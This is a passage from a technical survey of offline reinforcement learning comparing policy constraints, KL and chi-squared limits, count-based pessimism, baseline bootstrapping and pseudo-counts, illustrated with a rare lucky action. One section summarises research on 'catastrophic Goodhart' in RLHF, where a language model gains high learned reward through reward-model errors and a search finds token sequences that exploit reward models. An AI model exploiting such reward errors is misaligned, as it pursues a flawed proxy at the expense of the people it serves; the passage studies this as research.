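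The direction of this result is right, but the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, no policy can earn more than 100, and the bound drops below 100 only if the KL limit is under 0.00005 nats. For realistic limits, the table above is a better guide to how much improvement the constraint prevents. With a KL limit of 1 nat, the learner gains 0.11 per decision from a good B, out of a possible 0.5. The proof also bounds the difference between the two policies in both directions, so the constraint limits how much worse than the demonstrators the learner can do by the same amount as it limits improvement on them.

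Kumar and colleagues describe the trade-off with a bound on the final policy's average loss:

loss ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² · [C · E(max over π of the average δ under π) + α · (1 − γ)/γ]

The maximum is over all policies the rule allows. C measures how far those policies can move away from the states in the data, δ(s,a) is the largest one-step error in an action's estimate, and α is the value lost by excluding good actions. A looser rule lowers α and raises the other terms. In their small navigation example, unrestricted learning spread large errors from poorly covered actions to the estimates for well-covered ones. Evaluating only the demonstrators' own policy kept errors small but missed better routes. A support constraint did well at both limiting errors and finding better routes.

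B affects this bound through δ. Its one-step error is 0.75, and a support threshold of zero allows a policy that always takes B, so the maximum error over the allowed policies is 0.75. A ratio cap of 10 would reduce that maximum to 0.0075. Kumar and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a bounded error inside the support when the network is flexible enough, but this error remains because a flexible network only reproduces B's lucky reward more exactly.

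### From the definition to working algorithms

Enforcing a support constraint exactly is difficult with continuous actions, so practical methods use substitutes, some of which also limit probabilities. Kumar and colleagues' algorithm, BEAR, keeps the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the learned policy and the demonstrators below a limit. MMD compares two sets of samples by their average similarity. With unlimited samples, it is zero only if the two distributions match, so limiting it would act as a density constraint. BEAR relies on the observation that MMD computed from few samples behaves more like a test of support. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the justification for this approach as largely empirical and reports that BEAR became numerically unstable on some narrow datasets.

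*Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents SPOT, a method that constrains the behaviour probability β directly. The exact rule would require ln β to exceed a threshold in every state. Because there may be infinitely many states, each with its own constraint, SPOT requires only that the average of ln β across states exceed the threshold.

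The substitution matters for B, which an exact threshold of 0.01 would exclude everywhere. Under the average rule, the learner needs a mean ln β above −4.6. Since ln β is about 0 for A and −6.9 for B, the learner could take B in up to two thirds of all states like this one.

SPOT then turns the constraint into a penalty and chooses the action that maximises Q(s,a) + λ · ln β(a|s). It chooses B if λ is below 0.5/ln(999), or about 0.072, which is exactly the temperature at which exponential weighting gave B a probability of one half. Although SPOT is presented as a support constraint, it therefore protects against B about as well as a KL penalty does. Its policy switches abruptly from A to B as λ falls, instead of shifting gradually.

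*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* raises the opposite objection to SPOT, that SPOT's penalty discourages good actions when they are rare. The paper shows this on a grid with a single staircase path to the goal, where the demonstrators choose the correct move less and less often as they near the goal. A learner with a KL penalty copied this decline. SPOT chose well while the correct move was fairly common, but failed as it became rare.

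The proposed remedy is a fixed penalty for actions outside the support and no penalty for actions inside it. On medium-quality hopping-robot data, the method scored 100.9 and SPOT scored 86.0, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores about 100. With a threshold below 0.001, however, the learner would take B every time. The paper acknowledges that the method needs an accurate estimate of β because the penalty changes suddenly at the threshold. The method estimates β with a diffusion model, a kind of generative network. No model can estimate B's probability accurately from one sighting, so estimation error would determine whether B is allowed for any threshold within the wide interval given earlier.

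Mao and colleagues search around the recorded actions instead of estimating β, and prove that the neighbourhoods they search approximate the support when there are enough records. They chose a measure of approximation that is sensitive to outlying actions because one outlier can change which action looks best.

### Scores on standard benchmarks

Mao and colleagues compared the three categories and their own method, ANQ, on simulated robots. The table gives each method's total score for the three walking and running robots trained on data from random behaviour, for the same robots trained on expert data, and for all fifteen locomotion datasets. The last column covers the six AntMaze datasets. CQL lowers the value estimates for the learned policy's actions relative to recorded ones, which Mao and colleagues count as an implicit density constraint.

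| Method | Category | Random data (3) | Expert data (3) | All locomotion (15) | AntMaze (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | Density | 21.1 | 314.7 | 1,013.2 | 120.2 |
| CQL | Density | 30.5 | 301.3 | 1,010.2 | 218.0 |
| IQL | Sample | 26.4 | 314.3 | 1,033.1 | 392.4 |
| BCQ | Support | 14.9 | 305.2 | 968.0 | 142.8 |
| BEAR | Support | 19.0 | 253.9 | 581.7 | 142.0 |
| SPOT | Support | 51.2 | 315.7 | 1,139.9 | 359.6 |
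| ANQ | Neighbourhood | 67.2 | 319.1 | 1,194.5 | 441.6 |

SPOT and TD3+BC score almost the same on expert data, but SPOT scores more than twice as high on random data, which fits the argument for looser constraints. However, the type of constraint explains little on its own. The three support methods range from 582 to 1,140 on locomotion, a much wider spread than the gap between the density and sample methods. Differences in networks, value learning and tuning probably account for much of that spread.

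In a second test, Mao and colleagues mixed random and expert data in different proportions. ANQ generally did best, and its lead over CQL, IQL and SPOT grew as the share of expert data fell. Enlarging the neighbourhoods improved performance at first, but when they were enlarged too far, estimated values rose and sometimes diverged, and performance fell. Loosening the constraint therefore helps only if the value estimates don't grow too large.

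Han and colleagues' method, ACPO, adjusts the exponent on β during training. Its scores on nine locomotion datasets totalled 802.7, compared with 773.0 for SPOT and 692.6 for IQL. On AntMaze it scored 432.0, below two diffusion-based methods that scored 450.8 and 444.8.

They also tested ACPO on NeoRL2, a benchmark that simulates industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, with delays, outside disturbances and limited data. ACPO scored a total of 512.2 over seven datasets. TD3+BC came second with 448.6 and plain imitation third with 435.0, ahead of CQL at 396.7 and several methods that build a model of the environment or penalise uncertainty. Methods that stay close to the demonstrators were harder to beat here than on the standard robots. This would be expected if scarcer data and less predictable outcomes made the value estimates worse, but the benchmark changes too many things at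 once to isolate the cause.

ACPO's exponent usually rose early in training and fell later. Han and colleagues interpret this as a stronger constraint while the value estimates are poor and a weaker one as they improve. However, the update rule does not measure how accurate the estimates are. B's estimate would stay at 1 throughout training, and a falling exponent would give B more probability.

Han and colleagues found that errors in the estimate of β affect results. Two ways of modelling the demonstrators gave similar scores on most locomotion datasets, but one did clearly worse on two datasets from a walking robot. That model overestimated the probability of randomly perturbed actions, which weakened the constraint.

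### KL limits and very large errors

So far B's error has been at most 0.75. The choice between the divergences matters more when a rare action's estimate can be very wrong, for example because of a logging fault.

Let X be the overestimate of each action. Under a chi-squared limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average X under π − average X under β ≤ √(chi-squared) · (standard deviation of X under β)

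For A and B, the standard deviation is 0.024, so a chi-squared limit of 1 lets the average overestimate rise by at most 0.024.

A KL limit gives no such protection. Suppose B were one record in a million and overestimated by 23.7, so that the standard deviation of the overestimate was 0.024. A chi-squared limit of 1 would still let the average overestimate rise by only 0.024, but under a KL limit of 1 nat, B's probability could reach 0.095 and the average overestimate about 2.25.

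Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the extreme version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model learns to maximise a learned reward while a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). If the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from that model is arbitrarily close to zero.

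The proof raises the probability of rewards above t to c/t. The average reward then rises by roughly c or more, and the KL divergence is about (c/t) · ln((c/t)/Pr(X > t)), which shrinks to zero as t grows. For example, if Pr(X > t) = 1/t², c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the average rises by at least 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. The chi-squared divergence for the same change is about 100, and the amplification factor is 10 million. A chi-squared limit isn't always enough, because the chi-squared divergence also shrinks to zero for tails that fall more slowly than 1/t². A ratio cap still works for those tails if the average reward under the original policy is finite.

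Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise it. They prove that the learned reward rises sharply while true usefulness stays no higher than the original model's, a milder outcome than active harm. A faulty record that values B at 200 has a similar effect. A KL limit of only 0.01 nats allows B's probability to rise to about 0.008. The estimated reward then rises from 0.7 to 2.1, while the true reward falls by 0.002.

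Filtering has the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true usefulness and has a sufficiently heavier tail, outcomes selected for very high reward are no more useful on average than unselected ones. A quantilizer with a very small q would approach this case. Its cap would still limit the damage from any one action, but its choices would be no better than the demonstrators'.

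By contrast, when errors are light-tailed and independent, a KL penalty works, and true usefulness rises as the penalty weakens. As Kwa and colleagues concede, the errors are probably not independent in practice. They also note that training may not find the policies with very low KL, since these are only one family of high-scoring policies. Finally, they note that the problem cannot occur when the reward is bounded. Values between 0 and 1 are bounded.

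They measured the rewards two open reward models gave tens of thousands of sequences to find out which case applies to language models. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. The best one was so improbable under the original model that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence from that model, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02.

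A demonstrated action doesn't have that protection. The sequence from the search had a log-probability of about −1,340, whereas an action recorded once in a million decisions usually has a log-probability near −14. Taking such an action 1% of the time adds about 0.08 nats of KL divergence.

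## Count-based penalties and falling back on the demonstrators

A ratio cap treats an action recorded once in 1,000 decisions the same as one recorded 1,000 times in a million, although the second has a much more reliable value estimate. Other methods use the count itself, so estimates based on fewer records have less influence.

### The lower confidence bound

Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract a penalty from each action's average recorded reward and pick the action with the highest result, called its lower confidence bound (LCB):

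Q(a) − √(ln(2|𝒜|/δ)/(2N(a)))

Here |𝒜| is the number of actions and δ is the accepted chance that some action's true value lies outside its margin. The penalty is the Hoeffding margin that Jiang and Xie give for a single average, with 2|𝒜| in place of 2 so that it holds for all actions simultaneously.

With two actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 1.48 divided by the square root of the count:

- A scores 0.5 − 1.48/√999 = 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45.
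- B scores 1 − 1.48/√1 = 1 − 1.48 = −0.48.

The learner therefore picks A. A more permissive confidence level would not change this. Even as δ approaches 1, B's penalty is 0.83 and its score is 0.17, below A's score of 0.47.

B can overtake A if it has more records. If B's reward were always 1, eight of the 1,000 records would be enough. If B were bad and had eight records, all eight would show a reward of 1 in only about one in 65,000 datasets.

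The number of records needed depends heavily on the constant in the penalty. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses √(2 ln(4|𝒜|/δ)/N(a)), which is about twice as large. With that penalty, a good B would need about 28 records instead of eight.

### What the penalty guarantees

Chen and colleagues give a short proof of why the rule works. Let b(a) be the penalty and c any action to compare with the learner's choice. If every true value lies within b(a) of its estimate, then

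true value of c ≤ Q(c) + b(c) = [Q(c) − b(c)] + 2b(c) ≤ [Q(chosen) − b(chosen)] + 2b(c) ≤ true value of chosen + 2b(c)

The second inequality holds because the learner chose the action with the highest lower bound. The loss relative to c is therefore at most twice c's penalty, or 0.09 when c is A. The bound doesn't depend on actions like B, however much luck has raised their averages, whereas the loss from picking the highest average depends on the largest overestimate of any action.

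Rashidinejad and colleagues state the guarantee in terms of the coverage ratio introduced earlier, C, which here is 1 divided by the comparison action's share of the behaviour policy. If the number of decisions n is at least 8C · ln(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

loss relative to that action ≤ 2√(C · ln(2|𝒜|/δ)/n)

For A, the bound is 0.13. For B, C is 1,000, and the guarantee applies only once the dataset has about 24,000 decisions. The bound falls to 0.25 after about 280 decisions for A and 280,000 for B. The bound is conservative, since a good B would win after about 8,000 decisions, when the dataset would hold about eight records of B.

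The learner doesn't need to know C in advance. On the failure instance described earlier, the LCB rule's loss shrinks roughly as 1/√n instead of staying constant.

### When copying the most frequent action is better

If the demonstrators take the best action more than half the time, an even simpler rule does better. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that picking the most frequent action, without looking at the rewards at all, has an expected loss of at most

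exp(−n · D), where D = −½ · ln(4p(1 − p))

and p is the best action's share of the behaviour policy. With p = 0.6 and 1,000 decisions, this is about one in a billion, while the LCB bound is 0.17. With A's share of 0.999, ten decisions bring it to about one in a trillion.

The rule ignores rewards, so B's lucky reward can't lead it to select B. For the same reason, it would never select B even if B were good, however many times B appeared in the dataset, as long as A remained more common.

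The LCB rule includes both alternatives as extreme cases. With no penalty it picks the action with the highest average, and with a very large one it picks the most frequent action. Multiplying the penalty by ten would raise the number of perfect records a good B needs from eight to about 210 out of 1,000.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of the penalty is best for both kinds of data. The penalty must grow as a power of n to match the exponential rate when the best action makes up two thirds of the data. When the best action makes up only one sixth, a penalty that large makes the loss shrink more slowly than it could.

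This theorem covers problems with a single state. With two or more states, they show that the LCB rule matches the best achievable worst-case rate for every level of coverage, up to logarithmic factors. The rate is √(S(C − 1)/n) + S/n, where S is the number of states and C is now the worst ratio over states. The S/n term comes from states where the best action never appears in the dataset. No method can avoid that loss, so copying cannot achieve the exponential rate either.

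The proof uses a much larger penalty, √(2000 · ln(2S|𝒜|/δ)/N(s,a)). With two states like the one in the example, A's penalty would be 3.2 even with 999 records, and a good B would need about 750 records to be chosen over A. The theorem supports the form of the penalty, but the constant in the proof would work poorly in practice.

### Pessimism over many steps

When one decision leads to another, the learner has to apply the penalty to the later estimates before using them to value the earlier decision. In the earlier example, the learner can stop for 0.6 or continue to the choice between A and B. If it penalised only the choice to continue, the penalty would be just 0.05 after 1,000 records, and continuing would still look worth 0.85. If it penalises A and B first, the later state is worth 0.45 and continuing is worth at most 0.41, so the learner correctly stops.

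Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build this into each update. For a task with H steps and no discounting, the nth record of an action at step h changes its estimate to

Q_h(s,a) ← (1 − η) · Q_h(s,a) + η · [r + V_{h+1}(s′) − b]

with η = (H + 1)/(H + n) and b = c · √(H³ι²/n). Here c is a constant and ι is a logarithm of the problem size divided by δ. On the first record η is 1, so the estimate is the recorded outcome minus the full penalty. The learner never lowers V_h(s) once it has raised it. This is safe because each estimate is meant to be a lower bound, and the highest of several lower bounds is still a lower bound.

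With H = 1, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, B's estimate would be about −9.6 and A's about 0.05. A's estimate is low because it still includes part of the large penalties from its early records.

Shi and colleagues prove that this method finds a policy within ε of the best from roughly H⁶SC/ε² recorded steps, where C is the best policy's largest coverage ratio over all H steps. A second version reduces noise by estimating values relative to a periodically updated reference. When ε is at most 1/H, it needs about H⁴SC/ε² steps, which is a hundred times fewer for a ten-step task. Up to logarithmic factors, no method can succeed with fewer steps in the worst case.

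Chen and colleagues describe a method that first estimates a model of how actions lead to next states, then computes penalised values from it. The method achieves the best possible worst-case rate at every level of accuracy. They consider it open whether methods that skip the model can do the same in all regimes while still using less memory.

In these results, the required data grow in proportion to C but only logarithmically with the number of actions. Learning a best policy that relies on an action with a share of 0.001 may therefore take a thousand times as much data as learning one that the demonstrators already follow. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, call coverage of one optimal policy arguably the weakest assumption under which a learner can accurately find the optimal value. When B is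 good, the demonstrators meet that assumption by choosing B with any probability above zero, but the required dataset may still be too large to collect.

The form of the penalty matters more in long tasks. Chen and colleagues compare two forms, given here without constants and logarithms:

- a Hoeffding penalty, 1/((1 − γ)√N(s,a))
- a Bernstein penalty, √(variance of the next state's value/N(s,a)) + 1/((1 − γ)N(s,a))

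Suppose the choice between A and B repeats forever with γ = 0.99. A's Hoeffding penalty is 3.2 per decision, more than its reward of 0.5, so A's estimated value falls to the method's floor of zero. B's does too, so the learner has no basis for choosing between them. The Bernstein penalty depends on variance, which is zero for A because A always leads back to the same state. A's penalty is then only 0.1 per decision, and its estimated value is 40, reasonably close to the true 50.

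B's variance is also zero, but only because B has a single record. The second part of the Bernstein penalty covers this case because it equals 100, the full range of possible values, when the count is one.

### Copying the demonstrators below a threshold

Instead of lowering B's estimate, a learner can refuse to act on it. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, propose a method called SPIBB, which works in two steps:

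1. For each action with fewer than N_min records in a state, copy the behaviour policy's probability.
2. Give all the remaining probability to whichever other action has the highest estimate.

With any threshold above one, B keeps its probability of 0.001 and A gets the remaining 0.999. B's amplification factor is 1, and the learner loses 0.00025 per decision, as the demonstrators did. The LCB rule would lose nothing here, because it drops B. But if the learner later collects more data, SPIBB will keep producing records of B, which could eventually show whether B is good.

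The update targets follow the same rule. The next state's value uses the behaviour policy's probabilities for actions below the threshold and the maximum over the others. For A and B, this is the same as averaging over the behaviour policy, so the learner again stops at the earlier state.

Copying also avoids a weakness of ratio caps when a dataset has many different rare actions. In the failure instance with 500 records, a cap of 10 let lucky rare actions take up about 45% of the policy. SPIBB leaves them at their recorded total of about 9%, so it loses no more than the demonstrators do.

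The protection ends once B has N_min records. From then on, SPIBB gives B all the probability if B has the higher average. A bad B with exactly ten records still has a higher average than A 2% of the time, and a good B reaches a threshold of ten only after about 10,000 decisions.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is worse than the baseline by at most

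ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N_min) · ln(2|𝒮||𝒜|2^|𝒮|/δ)) − estimated improvement over the baseline

where |𝒮| is the number of states and V_max bounds the size of any return. For A and B with a threshold of 10, ζ is about 4, although rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learned policy is identical to the demonstrators'. Reducing the first term to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 16,000. The theorem shows that a high enough threshold is safe, but the case for using a threshold as low as 10 has to come from experiments.

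### Evidence for baseline bootstrapping

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a five-by-five grid where moves had random outcomes, and on randomly generated environments. They drew a new dataset and trained new policies 100,000 times, then reported the average performance over all runs and over the worst 1%. These experiments test low-count errors more directly than the robot benchmarks do, because outcomes vary and the worst runs include the datasets that were most misleading by chance.

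Laroche and colleagues report that SPIBB did better than existing methods on the random environments, both on average and in the worst runs. The competing methods included ordinary learning from the estimated model and a method that subtracts a penalty for rarely observed actions. They used the best setting they found for each competitor, so the choice of settings did not put the competitors at a disadvantage.

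They also tested a variant that can lower a rare action's probability but not raise it above the baseline's. B's probability stays at 0.001 if its one reward is 1 and falls to 0 if that reward is 0. This variant has no safety guarantee, but in the experiments it was safer than the original and did better in most scenarios. This is probably because most rare actions in a competent baseline are mistakes, so dropping those that look bad usually helps.

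SPIBB requires the behaviour policy as an input, which is rarely available when the demonstrators are people. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for the case where the learner estimates the baseline from the same data, in environments with finitely many states and actions. Estimating the baseline's probability of B is much less risky than estimating B's value. Even if B's recorded share of 0.001 were forty times too high, copying that share would lose only 0.00025 per decision.

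*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the hard threshold with a limit on policy change that depends on the number of records. Suppose, for illustration, that the sum of |π − β|/√N over the actions may not exceed 0.1. B's probability could then rise to about 0.10 with one record, and to 0.49 with 25 records among 25,000 decisions. A good rare action gains influence sooner than under a hard threshold, but with a limit this large, a single lucky record can again multiply B's probability by nearly a hundred.

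*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* summarises tests in which the hard and soft versions were the most reliable methods in finite environments and tied with the count penalty for the best average performance. In a task with continuous states, they beat the count penalty in both reliability and average performance. No state is likely to recur exactly in such a task, so these methods need a substitute for the count.

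### Shrinking estimates towards a baseline

Shrinkage moves an uncertain estimate part of the way towards a more reliable one:

shrunk estimate = baseline + w · (estimate − baseline)

The weight w is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences between actions rather than from noise. With more records, the noise falls and w approaches 1.

Suppose one rare action in twenty always gives a reward of 1 and the rest behave like B. The true values of rare actions then have a mean of 0.2875 and a variance of 0.027, and a single reward adds noise with an average variance of 0.178. The weight for one record is 0.027/(0.027 + 0.178), or about 0.13, so a reward of 1 gives an estimate of 0.2875 + 0.13 × 0.7125 = 0.38. This matches the Bayesian adjustment described earlier, under which the learner rejects B here but would take it if one rare action in five were good. An LCB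 rule would reject B in both cases because it does not use the proportion of good rare actions.

Whether shrinkage can correct the ranking depends on the baseline. If the learner shrinks B's advantage towards zero, it is still positive at any weight above zero. B's probability therefore rises less, but never falls below the demonstrators' rate.

*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of shrinkage to language models that learn tasks with many steps, such as shopping on a simulated website. The method isn't offline, because the model collects new attempts as it trains, but it has the same problem of crediting an action for a lucky result. It gives each action an advantage based on whether the whole attempt succeeded, plus a local advantage that compares returns from attempts that passed through the same state.

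To find how much weight to give the local part, they minimise its expected squared distance from the true advantage. The best weight is

w(s) = 1 − (average variance of returns for the same action)/(total variance of returns in the state)

In one example, the task was to put a cooled pot on a stove. In four attempts the agent washed the pot, which does not cool it, and one of the four succeeded because of later actions. An earlier method with a fixed weight gave washing an advantage of 4.13 in the successful attempt and −0.74 in the others. AdaStep cut the misleading positive advantage to 0.86 and moved the negative one to −0.56.

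AdaStep had higher task success than the fixed-weight method for all three language models on all three benchmarks, by 0.5 to 9.4 percentage points. In a separate check on 3,666 groups of attempts, its local advantages were also closer to estimates from held-out data.

This result applies only partly to B. AdaStep uses one weight for the whole state, so it can't give A's estimate more weight than B's. The weight for the example would be 0.25 if calculated from the true distributions. But the dataset shows no variation within either action, since A's reward was always 0.5 and B has only one reward. With these observed variances, the formula gives a weight of 1, which means no shrinkage.

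Wang and colleagues avoid that calculation by requiring at least two returns for every action in the group. For most groups that fail this test, they compared three default weights. Keeping the full local advantage gave success rates of 82.4% on the shopping task and 97.6% on a household task, while ignoring it gave 80.1% and 92.2%. Keeping weak evidence may be less dangerous in their setting than in offline learning, because their learner can correct a mistake in later attempts and an offline learner can't.

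### Corrected estimates in exponential weights

An imitator can use any of these corrected estimates in place of Q:

π(a|s) ∝ β(a|s) · exp((Q(s,a) − b(s,a))/τ)

The table shows the effect on B without clipping. The first shrinkage row is based on the assumption that one rare action in twenty is good, and the second uses a weight of 0.25 on both actions' advantages.

| Method | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | π(B) at τ = 0.1 | π(B) at τ = 0.05 |
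|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Lower confidence bound | 0.45 | −0.48 | 0.00000009 | 0.000000000008 |
| Shrinkage towards the average rare action | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.0003 | 0.00009 |
| Shrinkage of the advantage towards zero | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.0035 | 0.012 |

Once the penalty has reversed the ranking, lowering the temperature makes the learner less likely to choose B instead of amplifying the error. A penalty of about 35% of the Hoeffding value would just cancel B's apparent lead, keeping B's probability at the demonstrators' rate at every temperature. With a smaller penalty, B's probability would still approach 1 as the temperature fell.

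Multiplying the advantages by w has the same effect as dividing the temperature by w in that state. For example, a weight of 0.25 at τ = 0.1 gives the same policy as unshrunk advantages at τ = 0.4. This makes shrinkage easy to add, but it also means that shrinkage can only soften the preference for B.

A count penalty doesn't fix the bias towards gambles that arises when each record's weight depends on its own return. With 1,000 records of B among a million decisions, B's penalty is only 0.05. At τ = 0.1, the penalty reduces B's average weight from 37 times A's to 24 times A's.

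### Is pessimism the best rule?

Count penalties also reject good rare actions. The table compares the resulting loss with the loss under two other rules, averaged over the possible outcomes of B's single record. The optimistic rule adds the penalty instead of subtracting it.

| Rule | Expected loss if B is bad | Expected loss if B always pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound | 0 | 0.5 |
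| Highest average | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Optimistic rule | 0.25 | 0 |

Across these two possibilities, picking the action with the highest average has the smallest worst-case loss. The LCB rule does better on average only when fewer than one in nine rare actions are good, the threshold found earlier.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) make this objection in general form in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They study rules that score each action by its average plus α/√N, where a negative α is pessimistic and a positive one is optimistic. For fixed counts, they prove that every α within a suitable range has nearly the smallest possible worst-case loss. That loss depends on the action with the fewest records, because in the worst case that action may be the best one.

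They also prove that no rule is close to the best possible on every problem. A rule that does as well as possible on one problem does arbitrarily worse than the best rule on some other problem. If the dataset holds many records of bad actions and few of good ones, pessimism picks a bad action and optimism picks a good one. The reverse happens when the good actions are the ones with many records.

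*The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for data from a policy that chooses every action equally often. It gives the same bound on the data needed by a pessimistic method and by one that treats the estimated model as exact. The paper suggests that pessimism is unlikely to have a major worst-case advantage.

Buckman and colleagues had earlier argued for pessimism, and Xiao and colleagues name that paper among those whose claims they challenge. Buckman and colleagues argue that a learner that trusts its estimates may need data that are informative about every policy. A pessimistic learner can do well when the data cover only one good policy, because it chooses the policy that would do best in the worst world consistent with the data. They supported the argument with experiments on a small grid and four simplified Atari games.

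The two positions are compatible because they concern different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues allow any action to be the best, including one with a single record. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the demonstrators take the best action at least a given share of the time. On those problems, the LCB rule has a much better worst case than picking the action with the highest average.

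Xiao and colleagues themselves give two reasons to favour pessimism. First, they compare upper bounds on the loss when a random subset of the actions has unlimited records and the rest have one each. With ten actions, five of them with unlimited records, the pessimistic bound is lower than the optimistic one in at least 99.6% of cases. With two actions, as in the example, it is lower in at least 50%. Second, their simulations with 100 actions favoured pessimism when the data mostly contained a good action, with the others occasionally chosen at random.

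They also propose judging a rule's loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the best action's value from the data. Pessimism does well by that standard. But a large loss is acceptable under it when the best action has only one record, so a designer who expects some rare actions to be good has little reason to adopt the standard.

Pessimism relies on the usual action being a reasonable one, which is probably true for most demonstrations by competent people. This assumption is much weaker for a dataset with a few expert runs among many random ones, where the count penalty lowers the value estimates for the expert's actions most.

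## Measuring coverage when no state occurs twice

A count penalty works only if the demonstrators met the same state many times. With images, text or continuous readings, they may never meet the same state twice. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that sees 32-by-32-pixel images. For a state to recur, all 1,024 pixels would have to match, and slight camera noise makes that almost impossible. Every recorded action then has a count of one, however ordinary it is. A penalty based on exact counts lowers every recorded action's estimate by the same amount, so B keeps its lead over A.

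"Rare" therefore has to mean rare among similar states, so whether an action is rare depends on how the learner measures similarity. Suppose each of the 1,000 demonstrations of A and B happened in a slightly different state. The learner sorts the states into groups of equal size and applies exponential weighting at τ = 0.1 within each group.

| States per group | B's share of its group | π(B) within its group | π(B) averaged over all states |
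|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.94 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.13 | 0.13 |

With one state per group, the learner takes B exactly as often as the demonstrators did. Larger groups lower B's probability within its group but spread B over more states, so the learner takes B more often overall.

A count penalty would prevent this if it used the same groups. The lower confidence bound from the previous section ranks A above B in any group with at least three records of A. But a neural network has no explicit groups and may extend B's high estimate to states that the counting method treats as unrelated.

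### AWR with one action per state

Kozakowski and colleagues prove that when the data never contain two different actions in the same state, AWR copies the recorded actions, good and bad.

AWR's objective multiplies each record's ln π(a|s) by a positive weight. For discrete actions, ln π(a|s) can't exceed zero, so each term is largest when the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 1. If no state has two recorded actions, one policy can do this for every record at once. A record with a weight of 148 then has the same effect as one with a weight of 0.01, because neither shares its state with another recorded action. For Gaussian policies, the mean moves to the recorded action and the spread shrinks to its minimum.

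The proof requires a network that is large enough, and trains for long enough, to memorise the data. A smaller network cannot fit every record exactly, so the weights affect how it balances neighbouring records. The theorem also does not cover the policy's behaviour in new states, which depends on how the network extends its fit. When no state recurs, B's amplification must therefore come from generalisation between states. Each record's weight multiplies its effect on the network at every training step, so stopping early may spread B more widely than training until every record is fitted.

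Kozakowski and colleagues tested the cloning effect with a game called BitFlip. The state is a row of N bits and a step counter, and each of the N actions flips one bit. Turning a 0 into a 1 earns a point, and turning a 1 into a 0 loses one. A game lasts five moves and starts with at least five zeros, so the best score is 5. AWR and QWR, their modified version of AWR, each collected 1,000 moves per round for ten rounds.

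AWR's score began to fall at N = 8, where the game has 1,280 states. At N between 20 and 30, it had difficulty flipping even one zero. QWR still did well at N = 30, with about five billion states. These results fit the theorem, but raising N also adds actions, which could make the game harder for other reasons.

QWR compares several actions in each state. It samples them from the policy that collected the data and weights them by values estimated with a Q network. If the estimates are exact, QWR reaches the usual exponential policy in every recorded state. But if the network estimates B's value as 1 and A's as 0.5 in all 1,000 states, QWR gives B a probability of 0.13 in each, the same as when states recurred. QWR therefore avoids AWR's plain imitation, but it can amplify B again.

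### Pseudo-counts

A pseudo-count estimates how many similar records the dataset holds. One way to obtain it is from a density model, which assigns a probability to each state-action pair. Let ρ be the model's probability for a pair, and ρ′ its probability after training on that pair once more. If these behaved like recorded shares, they would equal n/T and (n + 1)/(T + 1), where T is the number of records. Solving for n gives

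n = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

For B, ρ is 0.001 and ρ′ should be 2/1,001, which gives a pseudo-count of 1. If the model learned slowly and ρ′ rose only to 0.00101, B's pseudo-count would be about 100. The pseudo-count therefore depends on how the model learns as well as on the data.

Hashing is simpler. It converts each pair into a short code and counts how often each code occurs. Kim and Oh (2023), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-based Conservatism*, use such counts in a method called Count-MORL. Their learner builds a model of how actions lead to next states, then trains a policy on simulated experience from that model. It lowers the reward of each pair by an amount proportional to

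min(1, √(2 ln(|ℳ|/δ)/n))

where |ℳ| is the number of candidate models and n is the approximate count. With exact counts, this expression bounds the total variation distance between the learned and true next-state distributions, with probability at least 1 − δ.

With 100 candidate models and δ = 0.05, the bound stays at its maximum of 1 until a pair has 16 records, so an action with 15 records gets the same penalty as one with none. B would get the full penalty.

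Kim and Oh's analysis assumes that the learner knows the reward function, which they consider much easier to learn than the transitions. B's error is in its reward, so their guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee would apply if B had instead been lucky in the state it led to. If B reached a good state a quarter of the time and its one record showed it doing so, the fitted model would predict that state every time. The total variation distance between the predicted and true transitions would be 0.75, within the bound of 1.

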